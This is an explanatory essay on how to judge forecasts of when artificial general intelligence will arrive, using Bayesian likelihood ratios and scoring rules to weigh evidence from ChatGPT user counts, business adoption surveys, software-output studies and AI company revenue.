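# Evaluating Adoption-Based and Expert Forecasts of AI Timelines

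## What a timeline forecast predicts and how evidence changes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Forecasts of when it will arrive, known as AI timelines, come from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels of experts, prediction platforms open to anyone, extrapolations of computing power or test scores, and mathematical models of AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes a large shift in these forecasts over about five years, from mid-century towards the near term.

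People who defend an early date for AGI often also cite the rapid growth in AI products' users and revenue, and the fact that many people who build or study AI systems expect AGI soon. How much either fact should change a forecast depends on exactly what the forecast predicts and how likely that fact would be if AGI were still far off.

### The date and the spread

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the years in which a chosen milestone might arrive, with some probability left for the possibility that it never does. Most summaries give only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. Two forecasters with the same median of 2040 can still disagree widely. One may put nearly all the probability between 2037 and 2043, while the other puts a fifth on the next five years and another fifth on dates after 2100.

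A timeline forecast can spread its probability over decades. On Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for the "first general AI system" was June 2033 as of late October 2025, according to the listing beside a related question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A quarter of the probability fell before October 2028, within three years, and another quarter fell after June 2045, almost twenty years away. The late tail is longer because a milestone can slip by decades but can't arrive before the forecast is made.

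An earlier snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of November 2031, with 2.3% of the probability after 2199. Between the snapshots the median moved by about a year and a half, a small change given that the middle half of the distribution stayed fifteen to seventeen years wide.

Some medians also depend on a condition that is easy to leave out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a spring 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% lowers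 the chance by 2050 from 50% to about 40%, and the chance reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine median answers to two separate questions.

### What has to happen

A date also means little without its milestone. The milestones "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour" come from surveys of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The Metaculus milestones have resolution criteria, which are written rules for judging whether a forecast came true. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* has the early wording of the easier question, now labelled "weakly general". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on another prediction site, repeats part of its rules. The "automated coder" milestone comes from the AI Futures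 Project, a forecasting group, and Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in 2016.

| Milestone | What it demands |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could take over every occupation completely |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | A single system passes a Turing test (passing for human in conversation) of the Loebner silver-prize type; scores at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to; reaches the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam; and explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |
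| Metaculus, "first general AI" | A single system meets four conditions, which include robotic manipulation and a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to catch it out |
| AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
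| Automated coder | AI can take over the coding work of an AI company |
| Transformative AI | AI causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution |

The labels are not reliable guides to the contents. Sarma and colleagues use "HLMI" for machines that outperform people at every task and, elsewhere, for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That second wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets a far lower bar. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, as the team discloses; the researchers directed and checked it.)

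A gap between two forecast dates doesn't always reflect a gap between two milestones. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median for full automation of labour fell 69 years after the median for HLMI. Yet occupations are bundles of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs that machines could do, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought very hard. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment, but the milestone requires only that machines could take over every occupation, not that they have done so. Some of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the question rather than from beliefs about AI.

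Precise criteria avoid that problem but create others. 80,000 Hours finds the "first general AI" conditions too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of the field, but also too loose, because they omit long projects and new scientific ideas. A system could do a large share of the world's office work without meeting them, or meet them and still be useless as a remote employee. Criteria can also become outdated, as with the "weak" question, which relies on the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. Metaculus' separate question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025. In its early wording, the "weak" question could resolve on a demonstration or on a credible statement by the developers that their system met the criteria. If anyone objected, the question's author and two AI experts would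 vote.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people often conflate when arguing about AGI. At the capability stage, a system that has the ability in question exists, probably inside the company that built it. At the deployment stage, widely used products or workflows include that ability. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or world politics are large enough to measure. Of the milestones in the table, only transformative AI belongs to the transformation stage. The panel's definition goes slightly beyond capability towards deployment, because it requires the system to be on sale at a tolerable price.

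In their example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both can be right. A laboratory might finish a system in 2030 that does most cognitive work as well as people do, and firms might then spend years on regulatory approval, liability and reorganisation before the employment figures changed. That lag would be fifteen years, shorter than the two to four decades between the first adoption of electricity in American manufacturing and productivity gains across the sector.

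The two forecasts are compatible, but they may still be unlikely to both come true. Software spreads through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help remove the obstacles to its own use. Anyone who expects that last effect to be strong has reason to doubt that both dates are right. The researcher and the economist may therefore disagree about the length of the lag, and no test of what a system can do in 2030 would settle that disagreement.

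User counts measure the deployment of existing systems, while a forecast of AGI concerns the capability of a system that, on most accounts, doesn't exist yet. Using user counts to forecast AGI therefore requires an inference, and probability theory provides a rule for calculating how strong that inference is.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

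posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

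In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI will arrive within five years. A chatbot then gains several hundred million users. The forecaster thinks this had a probability of 0.9 if AGI will arrive within five years and 0.7 if it won't, since a useful product can spread widely without being close to AGI. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29.

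| Illustrative evidence | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gains its users | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | about 24% |
| The chatbot fails to gain them | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | about 8% |
| A result four times likelier if AGI is near | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 50% |

The result that raises the forecast to 50% was improbable even assuming AGI is near, but it has a large effect because it would be even less probable if AGI were not near. The chatbot's success was probable either way, so it raises the forecast by about four percentage points. Its failure would have lowered the forecast by twelve.

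Those two movements balance. The forecaster gave the chatbot a 74% chance of succeeding, and a 74% chance of a small rise cancels a 26% chance of a larger fall. This is why good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, as FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) remarks. Every forecaster it tracked who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The post half expects to know the direction of the next revision too, and treats such hunches as a reason to revise now. Similarly, a forecaster who always expected AI products to sell well should barely react when they do.

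Pieces of weak evidence can add up if they are independent. Six independent facts with a ratio of 1.29 each would raise the forecaster's probability from 20% to just over 50%. But user numbers, revenue and executives' confidence have an obvious common cause, which is that people find the products useful. Once the forecaster knows the user numbers, the revenue is roughly what anyone would expect whether or not AGI is near, so its ratio is close to 1. Agreement between forecasting methods may have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues argue that the consistent shift towards earlier dates across independent methods strengthens the signal, but they also observe that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. To the extent that the errors are correlated, the agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests.

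The same arithmetic works on a whole distribution. Suppose the forecaster gives 20% to arrival by the end of 2031, 40% to the years 2032 to 2045, and 40% to later or never, and puts the probability of the chatbot's success at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. Multiplying each period's probability by the matching probability of success and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 24%, 43% and 32%. If the probability in the middle period is spread evenly across its years, the success of a chatbot with several hundred million users moves the median about two years earlier, from mid-2042 to the spring of 2040.

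The 0.7 is a judgement about what a world without imminent AGI would look like, and no source can supply it. When people disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is, they are usually disagreeing about that number.

### Keeping score

Once outcomes are known, forecasters can compare them with the probabilities they gave. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

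Suppose someone gives 80% to an AI system passing a certain exam this year and 30% to a parliament passing a certain law. The system passes and the law doesn't. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.065. Answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25, and being certain of the wrong answer both times would have scored 1. Two forecasts are enough to compute a Brier score, but showing calibration takes dozens. Even perfect calibration doesn't make forecasts informative. Someone who says 50% to a hundred questions, half of which turn out true, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

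There is no agreed outcome for AGI to put into the formula, though several prominent people have announced one. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". Neither gave a definition, test or threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In November, Elon Musk went further and declared that superintelligence was here, without identifying the model he meant, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Claims like these can't be used to score a forecast whose criteria specify particular tasks.

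Older predictions don't fill the gap. Some of the predicted dates have passed, but Sarma and colleagues note that the predictions were mostly informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. Even a clear arrival would provide only one outcome to score. A forecaster who had given it a 20% chance would get a poor score of 0.64. That forecast might still have been right, since events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen.

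So evaluation has to rely on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and skill at those may not carry over to longer-range ones. Superforecasters, people with records of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, according to research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues described in Hindustan Times's *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 300 days covers only a small part of most AGI timeline distributions. Changing the kind of question can also reduce accuracy as much as lengthening the horizon. AI systems built for forecasting now match the best people on ordinary questions, yet about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found such systems significantly worse on conditional ones ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), according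 to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

Questions about the near future are most useful when the forecast AGI date depends on the answer. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. If a forecaster expects AGI soon because that length keeps doubling, the year-end result can test part of that argument before AGI arrives.

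## User counts and measures of how AI is used

The hypothetical chatbot in the worked example had several hundred million users. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, and people who expect AGI soon often cite that growth as evidence for their view.

### The argument from adoption

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a July 2025 analysis from a research group that tracks AI trends, compares ChatGPT's adoption with that of technologies American households took up in the twentieth century. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households, and the telephone took about six. Epoch AI's fitted line shows the time to reach 70% falling from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extended to 2022, when ChatGPT launched, the trends predict about eight years to reach 10% of Americans and ten and a half to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10%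 of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly after just under two years, and 30% about six months later. ChatGPT therefore spread about four times as fast as the trends predicted, even though they already account for newer technologies spreading faster.

The comparison is between households and individuals, and between products such as microwave ovens and a free web page. Even so, ChatGPT clearly spread unusually fast.

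ChatGPT's user count may be evidence about when AGI will arrive. A product keeps a billion users only if they find it useful, and people use ChatGPT for homework, letters, code, recipes and legal worries. Usefulness across so many unrelated tasks is roughly what one would expect from a system on its way to doing most cognitive work. If AI products had failed to attract users, a short timeline would be much harder to defend. People also do more with ChatGPT over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence, because it counts every kind of task a user has ever tried and so can't fall. Adoption might also help to cause AGI, since revenue from users pays for larger models.

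Pokémon GO, a phone game from 2016, grew substantially faster than ChatGPT, although many news outlets in early 2023 called ChatGPT the fastest-growing app in history. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* traced the figure of 100 million users within two months to Similarweb, a web-traffic firm. It traced the claim of a record to an analyst at the bank UBS, who had said only "We cannot remember an app scaling at this pace".

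That check also has weaknesses. Epoch AI points out that the Pokémon GO figure counts downloads rather than monthly users. The game also had months of advance publicity, while AI Impacts found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch. The check took a day or two, and its author expected some mistakes. ChatGPT was still an outlier in the data. But if a mobile game can spread faster, speed of uptake alone is weak evidence that general intelligence is close.

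### Weekly users, monthly users

All the weekly figures come from OpenAI. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, comparing 100 million weekly users in 2023 with more than 800 million in October 2025. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects the company's announcements between those dates. The growth multiples below come from dividing these figures.

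| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | Multiple of the count about a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | |
| October 2024 | 250 million | |
| February 2025 | 400 million | |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | 3.5 |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 3.2 |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | 2.3 |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | 1.4 |
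| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.5 |

The latest figure is close to the one in the last row. OpenAI gave it as "more than 1.2 billion" at a press briefing on 2 December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, had said that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months. But OpenAI had already cited 1.2 billion in late September, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes. Two more months at Fry's pace would have taken the count past 1.4 billion by the December briefing. The growth may have come in a burst, or OpenAI may have been waiting for the next round number before updating its figure.

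News outlets ran headlines several times in 2026 saying that ChatGPT had reached a billion users. In May, the market research firm Sensor Tower counted a billion monthly users, according to Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users*. On 31 July, OpenAI announced a billion "active users" across all its products, including its coding tool, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The company did not confirm a billion weekly users for ChatGPT itself until August.

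Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month is included in the monthly count but in only one of about four weekly counts. Weekly counts are therefore smaller and harder to inflate with people who were just curious. Google and Meta publish monthly counts for their assistants, about a billion each, so TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns against comparing them directly with OpenAI's weekly count.

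### Why the growth has to slow

The number of weekly users grew by 50% between October 2025 and September 2026, to 1.2 billion. At that rate, it would reach 1.8 billion in 2027, 2.7 billion in 2028, about 4 billion in 2029 and 6 billion in 2030, and would pass the world's population in the middle of 2031. Growth must therefore slow well before then, whatever happens to the technology.

A standard model of how products spread, the logistic curve, makes the same point more gradually:

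growth rate = r × (1 − N / K)

N is the number of users, K is the largest number the product could ever have, and r is the initial growth rate. If K is five billion, the growth rate falls to 76% of its initial value at 1.2 billion users, half at 2.5 billion, and a fifth at 4 billion. A more capable product might raise r for a while, or K a little, but K can't exceed the world's population. In this model, a company could therefore build AGI in the same year that its user growth fell to 3%.

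AI adoption may already be slowing in the United States. In polling from Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 36.5% of US registered voters used AI tools at least once or twice a week in early summer 2025, and 38.9% did in November. Growth had shifted to other countries. ChatGPT's daily users in India grew sevenfold in a year, and by the end of that year India had more than twice as many users as the United States. New users in countries such as India and Nigeria reflect cheap phones and free accounts at least as much as new model capabilities.

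Free access probably also explains part of the jump in late 2026. In the week OpenAI confirmed its billion weekly users, it gave free accounts a better default model and lifted their limits on text messages, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. The next 200 million users arrived within about two months. The start of the school year may have helped too, since *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that people under 26 sent nearly half of all adults' messages.

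An AI product can gain users through wider distribution, even if the model doesn't improve. Epoch AI thinks Meta's assistant likely reached its claimed billion monthly users because Meta put it into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Some of those users may have triggered it by accident. Easier access can also add users, and since April 2024 people have been able to use ChatGPT without an account.

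Better models don't always bring faster growth. OpenAI reached a billion weekly users about seven months later than planned, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). Growth slowed in autumn 2025 after a user backlash against GPT-5, the company's new flagship model, and as competitors gained ground.

### What a billion users should do to a forecast

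The forecaster in the worked example gives AGI within five years a 20% chance. In October 2025 the user count is 800 million, and the forecaster considers whether it will reach a billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI expects to get there much sooner. The forecaster agrees that it probably will, and might put the chance at 95% if AGI is within five years and 92% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.92, or about 1.03, so reaching a billion would raise the forecast from 20% to 20.5%.

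The user count would have told a forecaster more in November 2022, when a billion weekly users for a chatbot within four years would have seemed a bold prediction. If the probability of that growth were 0.4 with AGI near and 0.2 otherwise (both invented numbers), the likelihood ratio would be 2, and seeing the growth would raise a 20% forecast that AGI was near to 33%. The 0.2 shouldn't be much lower, since products with no connection to AGI also reach a billion users. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Google Maps each reached a billion monthly users in five to eight years, according to PYMNTS.

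However, that factor of 2 applies to the whole series of milestones. It is the product of the ratios for each milestone, each calculated given the earlier ones. If growth to 800 million users accounted for a factor of 1.94, reaching a billion would add a factor of only 1.03. People who treat each new milestone as independent evidence are counting the same evidence several times.

### Which models people use, and for what

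In 2025 most ChatGPT users had little contact with the best models. According to Epoch AI, 6 million of ChatGPT's 110 million users were paying in January 2024, and 20 million of 500 million in April 2025, so the paid share fell from 5.5% to 4%. The rest mostly used free models that fell well short of the state of the art, or better ones with tight limits. User counts therefore mostly measure demand for systems some way behind the frontier, which makes them weak evidence of how close the frontier is to AGI.

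The share of OpenAI's weekly users who pay has risen since 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, together about 6.6% of its weekly users. By December Mediasat was reporting more than 100 million paying users of both kinds, about 8%. The earlier figures may not count business users in the same way, so a difference in counting could explain part of the rise.

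Chatterji and colleagues, most of them OpenAI employees, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. They used language models to classify one message from each, so that no researcher read anyone's chats. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but messages unrelated to paid work grew faster, and their share of the total rose from 53% to 73%. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages.

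The team also sorted messages by purpose. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and 11% only expressed a thought or feeling. Among work messages, 56% asked ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, but nearly three-quarters of those concerned writing. Across all use, about two-thirds of writing requests asked the chatbot to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user had supplied. The sample excludes business accounts and ends before agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were widely used, so it probably understates serious work in 2026.

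In Epoch AI's polling from late 2025, 58% of Americans who had used AI in the past week had used it to look things up, 32% for help with writing and 18% for technical tasks. Only a small fraction regularly used the reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Asking a model to recommend a dishwasher doesn't test whether it could run a research project.

Measures of AI use give conflicting results. Altman said in October 2024 that OpenAI's systems were handling 50 times as many tokens, the word fragments that language models process, as they had eleven months earlier. The number of users had grown by a factor of about 2.5 to 3, so use per person may have risen up to twentyfold, though some of that increase could come from longer answers rather than more questions. Pew Research Center surveys found hardly any change in how often people used AI systems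 between 2022 and 2024, but Gallup found that frequent use rose from 11% to 19% between 2023 and June 2025.

When OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, it reported over 2 million for Codex, its coding agent, or roughly one for every 450 ChatGPT users. The Codex figure is the closest thing to a count of people who delegate real work to AI. If AI had become able to do a week of a programmer's work unaided that month, the evidence would have been in how those 2 million people used Codex.

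### How many firms use AI

The official share of American firms using AI rose from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November, according to EIG, a US think tank. Most of the increase came from a change in the survey question. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau had been asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which ruled out marketing, bookkeeping and drafting emails. In November it began asking about use in any business function. On the old question, the share had risen gradually from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10%.

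AI use as measured by the new question has grown slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Because most firms are small and larger ones use AI more, the share of firms using AI understates how common it is in working life. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI over the winter, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Use also varies by industry. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives rates of 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail for early May 2026.

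Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own AI use. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and roughly that share were (Federal Reserve note, 2026).

None of these percentages measures how heavily AI is used. A firm where one person drafts newsletters with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has automated its accounts. Estimates also differ enough between sources that the choice of survey can make adoption look fast or slow. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated from the customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, that close to 40% of American businesses were paying for AI products, but cautioned that Ramp's customers may be early adopters. Some workers also use AI that their employers don't provide. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of recent AI users had used it for work, but only 18% said that their job provided a chatbot.

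### From more code to more software

AI use is most advanced in software, and two large studies from 2026 tracked output there as well as use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review and the company accepts. The study used records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

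The company reached its target in the tenth month, but announcing the target did little by itself. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI tools, then kept rising with practice, and doubled only after about nine months of use. At most a fifth of the gain came from people working more days. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Engineers didn't have to undo changes more often than before.

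Unlimited access and eager management favoured AI, so the researchers describe the gain as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. Developers also chose when to start, which leaves the exact size of the effect uncertain. Earlier studies found effects ranging from a 56% speed-up on isolated tasks to a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers.

A merged pull request isn't a finished product, though. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The estimated gains from adopting every generation of tools shrink at each step towards a release:

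| Measure of output | Estimated level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the team examined, but total use of apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. More of the new apps fail to attract even a modest number of users. These apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

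Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines what AI produces with human effort, and the two substitute poorly for each other. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A single stage with equal weights, chosen here for illustration, shows how tight that limit is:

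Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the AI's contribution, H is the human contribution, and Y is the output. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3). When A and H are both 1, Y is 1. If H stays at 1, doubling A raises Y to 1.21, and increasing A without limit raises Y only to 1.26.

The limit holds only while people have to supply H. If an AI system could review its own code and decide what was fit to release, the limit would loosen and output might quickly increase by a lot. So a 30% rise in releases would be expected if AI were decades from doing the whole job, but it might also occur shortly before AI could do so. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use or work outside software.

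### Electric motors and the speed of software

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, attributes the decades-long lag between factory electrification and productivity gains to a similar bottleneck. In older factories, a single steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which required new factories and managers who knew how to run them.

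Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect something similar of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to move as fast as people and institutions change. The company that He and colleagues studied is a small-scale example. Its gains were mostly in newer code, with almost none in the old code that everything else was built around.

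Software is easier to replace than the factory motors of 1910 were. Epoch AI found that customers who pay for Anthropic's models by the token move almost entirely to the latest one within two months of its release. The nine months it took to double a measure of output, with the old code lagging behind, is also far shorter than the decades David described.

AI might shorten the delay further by doing some of the rearranging itself. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents introduced in September 2026, each use a remote computer to browse websites much as a person would, so nobody has to rebuild the websites first. According to Mediasat, the user still confirms every payment. New models also take time to reach people's work. At the company in the pull-request study, use of new models took off some time after their release, when management rolled them out.

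Like the researcher and the economist in the RAND review's example, the two sides here disagree mainly about the length of the lag rather than the date of AGI. Low adoption is evidence against near AGI only to the extent that it reflects limits on what the systems can do. A business that doesn't use AI may have tried it and found it useless, had legal concerns, or never considered it, and the Census Bureau's headline percentage doesn't distinguish these cases. If a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is five years away, and thinks an adoption rate below 20% had a probability of 0.6 if it is and 0.75 if it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.8. Observing such a rate then lowers the forecast to about 17%.

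Fast adoption is likewise weak evidence for short timelines, because a free product that is good at answering questions and editing prose can gain a billion users while being unable to do most jobs.

### Adoption data that would say more

The tasks people trust AI to do alone would provide better evidence. The most useful measure would be how many hours these tasks would take a skilled person, counting only work that nobody checks until it is finished. It would need to be paired with the share of results that people use without redoing them, because careless firms can delegate work that AI does badly. For example, a survey might find that a fifth of large firms routinely gave AI projects that would take a skilled person several weeks, and used most of the results without redoing them. That finding could be four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, like the evidence that raised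 the forecaster's probability to 50% in the worked example.

Some partial data of this kind exist. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%, with the steepest rise after Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Between October and February, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 800 million to just over 900 million, one of the slower periods of growth in the series. Labels from one company are weak evidence, and the company's own rollout of the tools makes the timing harder to interpret. Still, its developers seem to have delegated more work to AI in response to a better model, with no similar response in ChatGPT's user count.

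GitHub data provide a rougher check on autonomous agents, which work without supervision. Demirer and colleagues attribute about 10% more releases to autocomplete tools and about 20% more to interactive agents, which work alongside the developer. Together these roughly account for the 30% increase, leaving little to attribute to autonomous agents.

Reviewing habits are harder to interpret. When engineers approve AI-written changes without comment and rarely have to undo them, the code may be good enough to need no review, or the reviewers may be too busy to check it. Experienced engineers could find out which by carefully reviewing a random sample of the changes approved without comment.

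## Revenue, investment and market prices

Revenue could add information to a forecast of AGI because user counts did not reliably predict it in 2026. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by August, but OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, while Anthropic, whose growth comes largely from a coding agent, took in about $17 billion.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe and someone who leaves a coding agent running all night each count as one user, but the second brings in far more revenue. A company that keeps raising its AI spending presumably thinks the work is worth the money. Revenue also isn't capped by the world's population, as user counts are, and it funds the computing power used to produce better models. These are good reasons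 to take revenue more seriously than user counts, although customers also pay for tools that only help their staff.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's booked revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. These are the most reliable figures because the company filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Most other revenue figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year.

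| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $5.5 billion | $0.9 billion | Epoch AI's figures |
| End of 2025 | $30.4 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | (included at left) | Epoch AI's figures |
| July 2026 | About $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together | (included at left) | Epoch AI's figures |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion, or nearly $70 billion | $71 billion | OpenAI: unnamed sources; Anthropic: company filing |
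| End of October 2026 | | $81 billion | Company filing |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | | Unnamed sources |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey. The July figure comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Both sources found that forecasters had badly underestimated revenue. Anthropic's October run rate and the $10 billion rise since September come from *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

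Reports of OpenAI's annual recurring revenue in September differ widely. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported nearly $70 billion, citing people familiar with the company's finances. Reuters reported $50 billion, citing one unnamed person, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), also citing an unnamed person, reports that revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter. If that growth was steady, a rough estimate of the run rate at the end of September is $49 billion. The same calculation for Anthropic gives $82 billion, about 15% above the figure it filed. An error of that size wouldn't explain the gap between $49 billion and $70 billion, so the Reuters figure looks more likely, unless the higher one used a different definition.

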